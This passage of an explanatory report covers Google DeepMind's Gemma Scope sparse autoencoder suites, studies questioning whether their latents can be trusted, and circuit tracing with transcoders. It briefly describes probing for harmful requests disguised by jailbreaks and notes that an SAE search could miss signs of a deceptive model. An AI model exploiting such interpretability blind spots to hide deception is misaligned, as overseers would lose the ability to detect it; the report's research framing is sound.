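| Widths available at every layer | 16k and 65k for the 2-billion model; 16k and 131k for the 9-billion model | 16k and 262k |
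| Largest width | About 1 million, at three layers of two models | About 1 million, at four layers of every model |
| Active latents per token | Several levels for each SAE | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers |
| Other tools | Transcoders for the 2-billion model | Transcoders for every layer, and some tools that span several layers |

The 2-billion model has 26 layers and the 9-billion model has 42. Three places per layer and two widths for each give 408 SAEs, nearly all of the "more than 400" that Google DeepMind advertised. Counting each sparsity level separately gives more than 2,000 files. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation, are mainly for tracing how latents affect each other.

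Lieberum and colleagues also released a series of SAEs for one middle layer in each of the two smaller models, each SAE twice as wide as the last, from about 16,000 latents to 524,000, so that outside researchers can see how features split as the dictionary grows. Gemma Scope 2 includes a similar series at four depths in every model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27-billion-parameter model). It also includes some SAEs trained more than once from different random starting points, so that researchers can check whether a latent appears every time or only by chance.

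The most important improvement is that the tools now cover every layer of the largest model. With the 2024 suite, researchers could follow a computation through every layer only in models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and some behaviours appear only in bigger models.

The documents for Gemma Scope 2 label sparsity levels inconsistently. The technical paper gives numerical targets, but Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* uses "small" for 10 to 20 active latents, "medium" for 30 to 60 and "big" for 90 to 150. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the chat models, uses "large" for 60 to 150. An SAE with 75 active latents would therefore be "large" on that page but have no label in the announcement. Each SAE's configuration file gives the exact figure, which is the one to quote in a paper. The width labels also differ, but the paper's 256k and the announcement's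 262k both mean 262,144 latents (256 × 1,024).

The announcement recommends a residual-stream SAE with 262k latents and medium sparsity for most purposes. It suggests considering 16k latents for tracing circuits, because the computation required rises quickly with the number of latents.

### SAEs for chat models

A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training, during which it also learns to refuse harmful requests. Most of the 2024 suite covers base models, so anyone studying refusals had to rely on SAEs that might not work on chat models.

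Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the 9-billion-parameter base model also work on its chat version. They generated 1,024 chat responses and reconstructed the activations with both the base model's SAEs and SAEs trained on the chat model. The base model's SAEs damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more, but were noticeably worse at matching its activations. The researchers guess that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word.

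Those new features could still be very important for safety. A model might rarely use a feature that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so an SAE without that feature could still perform well on average.

Gemma Scope 2 has a chat version of every SAE. Google DeepMind started each one from the finished SAE for the base model, then continued training it on the Gemma chat model's responses to real prompts. This takes less time than training from scratch. It also makes the two versions easy to compare, because most latents keep their position in the dictionary and a researcher can look for the ones that changed. DeepMind trained the few chat SAEs in the 2024 suite on ordinary documents with chat formatting added, which resemble real conversations less closely.

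### What the suites cost

An SAE needs two large grids of numbers, each with n × M entries. It also needs a threshold and an adjustment for each latent, and one adjustment for each number in the activation:

parameters = 2nM + 2M + n

The four-latent example has 35 parameters. A residual-stream SAE with 262,144 latents for the 27-billion-parameter model has about 2.8 billion, assuming the usual figure of 5,376 numbers in an activation. That is more than twice as many as the entire 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has, and the SAE covers only one place in one layer. At 32 bits per parameter, it would take up about 11 gigabytes. The 16k-latent version would have about 176 million parameters, which is much easier to run on ordinary hardware.

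Google DeepMind says it trained over 1 trillion parameters in total for Gemma Scope 2, compared with hundreds of billions for the 2024 suite. It stored roughly 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as it did for the earlier suite.

Activations took up most of the storage in 2024. An SAE learns from billions of them, and running the language model again each time would be slow and expensive. Saving the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes, and doing so for every layer of the two smaller models took about 17 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once. Training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so they had several training runs share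 each stream of data.

Tools that cover several layers at once take more compute to train, because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind reduced the compute needed by building these tools from the latents of already trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out any latent that closely duplicated one from an earlier layer. Outside researchers could now start from the same published SAEs.

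Lack of data, as well as money, is an obstacle for a group that wants to repeat the work. Google DeepMind trained the SAEs for base models on text resembling Gemma's training data, which it doesn't publish. Bussmann and colleagues used a public collection called the Pile instead. An SAE can only learn about concepts that appear in its training text, so the choice of text could affect which features it finds.

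### How well the reconstructions work

Google DeepMind's main test is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. If the reconstruction leaves out something the model needed, the model will get worse at predicting the next token. The researchers measure how much this raises the model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. They ran these tests on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

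A second measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A score of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of one means it is no better than that guess. The Matryoshka SAE that explained 70% of the variation would score 0.3. This measure treats every part of an activation as equally important, whereas the first measure shows whether the missing part mattered to the model.

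In both suites, SAEs on the residual stream raised the prediction loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although all three left a similar share of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier layers can only reach later ones through the residual stream. A small error there affects every later layer, while even a large error in one MLP's output changes the stream only slightly.

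SAEs from the 2024 suite worked best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because their training text was mostly English. Reconstruction was nearly perfect for the first few tokens of a passage and then quickly got worse. Errors are therefore likely to be larger than average in long or multilingual conversations.

Google DeepMind used another language model to judge whether the latents in Gemma Scope 2 make sense. The model received passages where a latent was active and passages where it wasn't, and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then received a shuffled set of passages and tried to use the explanation to pick out the ones where the latent was active. Latents that were active less often scored slightly better. Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents gave better reconstructions without making the latents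 much harder to explain.

The interpretability scores in the technical paper are for the 1-billion-parameter base model, while the public demonstration and much of the safety interest concern the 27-billion-parameter chat model. A good score shows that someone can predict when a latent will be active, but it doesn't show that the explanation covers every case or that the model uses the latent for anything.

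For the 2024 suite, Lieberum and colleagues reproduced an earlier study in which people rated latents from the 9-billion-parameter model. The raters found JumpReLU latents about as easy to interpret as those from two competing designs, so the case for JumpReLU rests on its better reconstructions. The papers for both suites acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably.

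### Is there a suite for Gemma 4?

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that the models have built-in support for calling external tools and that the larger ones can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once. Both features would be useful for research on AI agents. But in August, Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offered nothing for Gemma 4. Google may never release an official suite, since Google DeepMind had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2.

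The closest substitute is the independent set of SAEs from June. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a Matryoshka SAE with 131k latents for layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* lists another, with 65k latents, for layer 17 of one of the small models.

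## Can the features found by sparse autoencoders be trusted?

Researchers claim that SAE latents can rebuild a model's activations, match concepts the model uses, and help with practical tasks more than simpler methods do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an SAE could rebuild activations well from directions the model doesn't use, and a latent that matches a real concept could still detect it poorly. The Gemma Scope SAEs rebuild activations reasonably well, but it's much less certain that their latents match real concepts or outperform simpler methods.

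### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from a known list of 3,200 directions. Each activation was 100 numbers long and combined about 20 of those directions. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once to match the data.

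In the more realistic version of the test, some directions appeared far more often than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK found 43% of the true directions, but JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK found only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU and Matryoshka types. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, and the other three found almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variation.

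The test may be harder than real conditions in one respect. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity (a measure of overlap, where 1 means identical) of about 0.1 when activations have 100 numbers, but only 0.02 when they have 2,304, as in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. More overlap gives an SAE more ways to nearly reconstruct an activation from the wrong features. In another respect the test may be easier, because it leaves out the tendency of real concepts to occur together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make the problem harder.

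TopK's success depends on keeping the right number of latents per input, and nobody knows that number for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK found 98.4% of the true directions when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4% when it kept 50.

### Comparing SAEs with partly random ones

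Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from a middle layer of the same Gemma 2 model, but restricted what some of them could learn. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder's weights at theirs in another. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions change, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or more.

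In one fact-editing test, the researchers run the word "Paris" through the SAE, replace some of the latents' values with those from "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

| Version | Variation explained (JumpReLU) | Fact-editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
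| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the real ones, and language models could explain their latents almost as well (0.88 against 0.90). But soft-frozen SAEs are far from random and still have plenty of room to learn. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated concept, compared with about 0.02 by chance.

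The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse than trained SAEs at reconstruction and fact editing. They came much closer when the researchers picked one latent to classify text by topic, language or sentiment. At one setting, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a few will match almost any category by chance, so a latent that predicts a label well is weak evidence that training found a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not a judgment on SAEs, which seems right.

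### The benchmarks are noisy too

Most of these tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures, first by running each five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and changing only the random seed. On the one-latent classification test, two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from a single run of each, so the tie at 0.70 could hide a small real difference. On the fact-editing test, a difference of 0.004 is enough, so the frozen SAEs' lower score there is probably real.

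Two of the measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, had worse problems. Both delete latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would mean an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and 4 of those 7 just measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design scored best with each seed. Readers should probably ignore a claim that a new type of SAE beats the old one by a point or two if each was trained only once.

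The most reliable measure was a classification test on 113 datasets. It adapts a method from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compiled the datasets to test whether SAEs beat simpler classifiers.

### What a latent responds to and what it does

A latent's label can be too broad or wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that appeared to detect mentions of living rooms. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The latent scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, and it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Another latent had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors" but identified things connected with Italy almost perfectly.

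Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the latent. A better test is to ablate the latent, which means setting it to zero, and measure how the output changes. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this figure, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40%.

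They chose that example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four public pairs of models and SAEs. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what an ablation would do. One extrapolates from how the latent and the output vary together across prompts. The other uses the gradient:

predicted change in output ≈ Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the edit to the activation, and ∇F is how much the output would shift for a small change in each of the activation's numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91 to 97% of cases, and the extrapolation in only 17 to 35%. The extrapolation did worse than chance probably in part because it used only the last token, and so predicted no change for latents that were active earlier in the prompt.

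Some latents pass a test of this kind. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated from the weights alone which next words each latent should make more likely. In about a quarter of the latents for two Gemma 2 models, those words were close variants of one another, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "freezer". They then ablated 100 such latents per layer in a Gemma model and a Llama model, and for each one also ablated a latent of matching strength whose words formed no clear group. The latent with the clear group had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88 to 100% of pairs, usually by a wide margin.

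The figure of a quarter depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. The remaining latents aren't necessarily meaningless, since some may affect which earlier words the model attends to. The test also relies on groups of similar words, so it is best suited to simple concepts. The concepts that matter most for safety, such as deception, may not have such a group.

Ablation and other edits can also mislead researchers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using before. The researchers had found a way to control the model without learning how it normally worked.

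### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs could help detect when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters to developers. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Because a probe is trained on labelled examples and an SAE isn't, they expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

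They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Other prompts placed harmful text inside a harmless request, such as asking how many words the text had. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that the classifiers hadn't seen.

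The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did much worse. Classifiers that combined several latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

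The exact cause of the failure is unclear. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have worked poorly. Or the model may have the relevant concepts, but the SAE learned them badly or missed some. Smith and colleagues think several of these explanations are probably true at once.

Because of these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It said SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably put too much effort into them, though it didn't call them useless. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on test models that deceive, and on models that reason at length. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, and made its chat SAEs using the method this project had recommended.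 The harmful-intent results come from the older suite, so the new SAEs might do better.

### The same comparison on 113 tasks

A single task could have been a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, mostly with Gemma Scope SAEs on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier and picks whichever does best on held-back data, then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the final results.

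With plenty of good data, results got slightly worse. The team then tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs, with as few as two training examples or with very unequal numbers of positive and negative ones. Neither gave SAEs an advantage on average. The team also compared one SAE classifier directly with an ordinary one, both when up to half the training labels were wrong and on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The SAE classifier did no better on average in either case.

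When both used only the last token of each prompt, SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use latents from every token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could use the whole prompt too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team was repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

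Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, as well as on Gemma Scope, so the two negative results aren't fully independent. But neither man had an obvious reason to want Gemma Scope to fail, and the team writes that it had hoped SAEs would outperform the alternatives. The paper also leaves open that more work on the SAE classifiers could help, provided that researchers put as much effort into improving the alternatives.

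### The case that bad labels are to blame

SAEs had also done much worse than simple alternatives at steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. In this test, a model responds to ordinary instructions while a researcher steers it to include a particular concept. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

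Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the latents were better than their labels. The original test had relied on Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. If a latent was often active on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others, they labelled it "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a steering strength for each latent separately.

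With these labels, Gemma Scope latents from several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for steering. The steering can be oddly precise. When the alcohol latent was turned up, the model still translated "good evening" into French correctly, but it added a reminder to drink responsibly.

Prompting, the simplest baseline, still outperformed SAEs, although the paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because the AxBench figure comes from different concepts. Simple tags such as "baseball" are easier to work with, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the new labels nearly closed the gap with prompting on including the concept, and that easier labels alone wouldn't explain this. Their method did not work well on a Llama model with a different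 suite of SAEs.

The result still matters to anyone who has tried a latent from Neuronpedia and found that it didn't behave as labelled, because the latent itself may be fine. But the new labels need tagged data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't. A researcher who has such data can also steer without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on one group of texts from the average on another and adding the difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a Llama model into a chosen language, in which this method scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with SAE latents, although the two used different layers.

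### Finding things nobody was looking for

Unlike a probe, which can only test for something a researcher has already thought of, an SAE lists what is active, including things nobody asked about. Many researchers now consider this the best reason to use an SAE.

In Google DeepMind's experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to detect question marks, and they realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. A classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks without learning anything about harm. They fixed the data before the final comparison. The linear probe beat the SAE in that comparison, but its excellent score was partly due to the correction that the SAE had prompted.

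Kantamneni and colleagues similarly came to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset because of a latent that responded to ungrammatical text. A vote of three language models then disagreed with about 25% of the dataset's labels. Another latent showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But they later found that an ordinary classifier could reveal both problems. They used it to find the full-stop pattern by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

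The advantage of SAEs here is therefore mostly convenience, which matters a lot when the SAEs and a searchable website already exist. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes. They also point out that the SAEs don't have to belong to the model under study. Someone could use Gemma's SAEs to look for faults in a dataset before training a much larger model on it.

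Lamsiyah and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give similar advice. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect something known, and trying directions taken straight from activations before using an SAE to control a model. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a researcher wants to explore or to ask many different questions with the same set of latents. They think much of the disagreement between studies comes from different baselines, labels and ways of choosing latents, and researchers haven't yet run enough matched experiments to separate those effects from the quality of the SAEs.

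Errors matter less in exploration, because a researcher who checks a false lead loses only time. Missing latents are more dangerous. If a researcher searches a suite of SAEs for signs of deception and finds none, the model may still be deceptive, because SAEs tend to miss rare concepts and the model might seldom use the concept of deception.

### What an outsider inherits, and what they can check

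Researchers who use Gemma Scope all accept Google DeepMind's choices of training text, dictionary size and sparsity, along with the effects of the random seed. Those who use Neuronpedia's labels also inherit the mistakes of the language model that wrote them. Papers that find the same surprising latent in the same Gemma Scope SAE therefore do not independently confirm one another.

Many of the useful checks are easy to run because Google released the model's weights as well as the SAEs. Researchers can train a linear probe on the same activations to see whether the SAE adds anything to a detection task, and a second probe on the reconstructions to see whether they lose relevant information. To test a feature's label, they can check whether the feature still activates when the text is translated or paraphrased, and whether it stays inactive on examples that only superficially match the label.

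Edits need more care. A researcher who replaces an activation with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once, the chosen latent and everything that the SAE failed to capture. The usual solution is to add only the difference:

x′ = x + W_dec · (f′ − f)

Here f is the original list of latent scores and f′ is the edited one. In the omelette example, the activation was (1, 2, 3) and the food latent contributed (1.32, 1.76, 0). Turning food off this way gives (−0.32, 0.24, 3). Using the edited reconstruction instead would give (0, 0, 3) and lose the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researcher should then make an edit of the same size with an unrelated latent, as Liu and Deng did, because any large enough change will affect the output.

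None of this work requires a lab's budget. The gradient method takes one extra pass through the model per prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their steering code on a gaming graphics card, and most of their forums took less than 24 hours on a single data-centre machine.

Checking whether a latent depends on the random seed is harder. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat training runs for only some of its SAEs, so an outsider would usually have to train new ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens of text, which took about 12 hours on one A100 chip. A university group could do that several times for one layer of a small model, but not for every layer of the largest Gemma model.

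Outsiders can't fully check the training text. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that their method worked best for popular topics because those topics appeared more often in the text Google DeepMind used to train the SAEs. They couldn't confirm this because Google hasn't said whether that text included Stack Exchange.

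## How does circuit tracing work on open models?

A sparse autoencoder shows which latents are active at one place in a model, but not how they led to the answer. Circuit tracing is meant to recover the steps in between. It produces an attribution graph of how the latents influenced one another on a single prompt. Anthropic developed the method on its own models and published it in March 2025, two months before releasing circuit-tracer.

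### Replacing the MLP layers

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output. The SAEs would show which latents were active before and after the layer. But because an MLP is nonlinear, the researcher would have no simple way to calculate how much each input latent contributed to each output latent.

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It is a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. As in an SAE, each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. If the decoder direction of one latent overlaps with the encoder direction of a later one, the earlier latent helps to activate the later one, and anyone with the weights can calculate by how much. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for this purpose in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

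Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that set out Anthropic's method, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A latent in a CLT reads from the residual stream at one layer but adds to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of latent activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. An ordinary per-layer transcoder has only the last term of the sum.

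Training works much as it does for an SAE, with the squared errors summed over all layers. The penalty on active latents uses a function (tanh) that rises quickly and then levels off, so a strongly active latent is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Researchers can replace every MLP in a model at once with a trained CLT. Ameisen and colleagues did this to an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million latents. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them, and a replacement that disagrees with the original model half the time can't explain much of its behavior.

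For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They start with the plain swap and add an error term to each MLP's predicted output, equal to the MLP's actual output on that prompt minus the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and freeze the factors the model uses to rescale its activations. This leaves each latent's threshold as the only nonlinear step.

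The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point. The models agree on that prompt but can diverge after any change.

### The attribution formula

The effect of a source latent s on a later target latent t is:

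A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input. For a CLT, the weight is:

w(s→t) = sum over ℓ of W_dec,s(ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · W_enc,t

The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. J describes how the frozen model carries a direction from layer ℓ at the source's token to the target's layer and token, either directly along the residual stream or through attention. One backward pass from each target gives all its incoming effects.

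Because everything except the thresholds is now linear, the total input to a latent is just the sum of the effects on it:

h_t = sum over s of A(s→t)

The graph also includes the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace what produced them.

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table uses invented numbers and treats groups of latents as single ones.

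| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 5 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Error term | Texas | | 0.5 |
| Texas | "Say Austin" | 4.5 × 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Capital | "Say Austin" | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | "Say Austin" | 5 × 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Error term | "Say Austin" | | 0.3 |

The Texas latent receives 4.0 + 0.5 = 4.5. If that's above its threshold, its activation is 4.5. The "say Austin" latent receives 5.2, of which 52% comes from Texas and 19% directly from Dallas. This would mean the model works out the state first but also uses a shortcut from the city to the answer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers from five organisations, reports both routes in the real graph for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

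Dallas also acts through Texas. It supplies 89% of Texas's input, so its total influence on "say Austin" is 0.19 + 0.52 × 0.89, or about 65%. A real graph has far too many routes to add up by hand, but a matrix calculation covers them all:

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

Each entry in P is one effect's share of the total effect on its target, ignoring signs. P² covers two-step routes, P³ three-step routes, and so on. I is the identity matrix.

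Researchers use the same calculation to measure how much of an answer the graph leaves unexplained. In the example, the error terms account for about 12% of the total influence, directly or through Texas. The remaining 88%, which comes from the words of the prompt, is called the replacement score.

### Pruning the graph and testing it

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. On a prompt about an invented acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236.

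Researchers then read the graph, label the latents and combine similar ones into groups called supernodes. For a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method worked in every case.

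The finished graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing latents in the original model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this for the Dallas prompt with Gemma 2 in *circuit-tracer*. They found latents for California by graphing a second prompt, about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

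In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), suppressing the Texas latents alone made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" latents instead made it answer "Texas". In each case the model seems to have lost one step and carried out the other. These results are more informative than a drop in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model could cause.

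The tests are still easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents well below zero to change an answer, and they chose the strengths by trial and error. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. And with attention frozen, suppressing one latent almost automatically has the predicted direct effect on the next, so the real test is whether the effects further along the chain also appear.

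In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later latents with the graph's prediction. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. But when they changed an activation in both the original model and the local replacement model, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore safer to rely on than a long chain of arrows.

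### Why CLTs give simpler graphs

Models often repeat information across layers. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so an early signal would become relatively weaker if later layers didn't strengthen it. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a separate latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent can write directly to all later layers, so the CLT graph showed Copenhagen in the first layer without the chain.

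In an example where the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer transcoders each had 10 million latents, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths also have fewer points where one missing latent can break the path.

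The simplification can hide steps that the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthened each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. If the original model does work that way, the CLT's simpler explanation is wrong.

Skip connections may provide the same benefit with less compute. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its output, which is exempt from the penalty on active latents. The latents then only have to model what the linear path can't. A latent's output can also pass through the skip paths of later layers, much as if the latent had written to those layers directly.

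Skip transcoders should give sparser graphs, but in practice the gains were small. When Lindsey and colleagues tested them on GPT-2, reconstruction improved at the same sparsity, but replacement scores mostly got worse. They suspect that the skip paths also carry errors forward. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip transcoders helped, though less than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### What a CLT costs

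CLTs are expensive because a latent needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. For a model with L layers:

decoder grids = L(L + 1) / 2

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. A CLT for the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42 layers, would need 903.

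The larger of two open CLTs for the smaller model has about 2.5 million latents. Each latent has one encoder direction and, if the latents are spread evenly over the layers, an average of 13.5 decoder directions. Each direction is 2,304 numbers long, which would give the CLT about 84 billion parameters, at least 30 times as many as the model it is meant to explain.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 for the 2-billion-parameter model. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours. A university group could probably afford the first and might struggle to afford the second. Memory can become a problem before computing time does, because all the layers have to train together.

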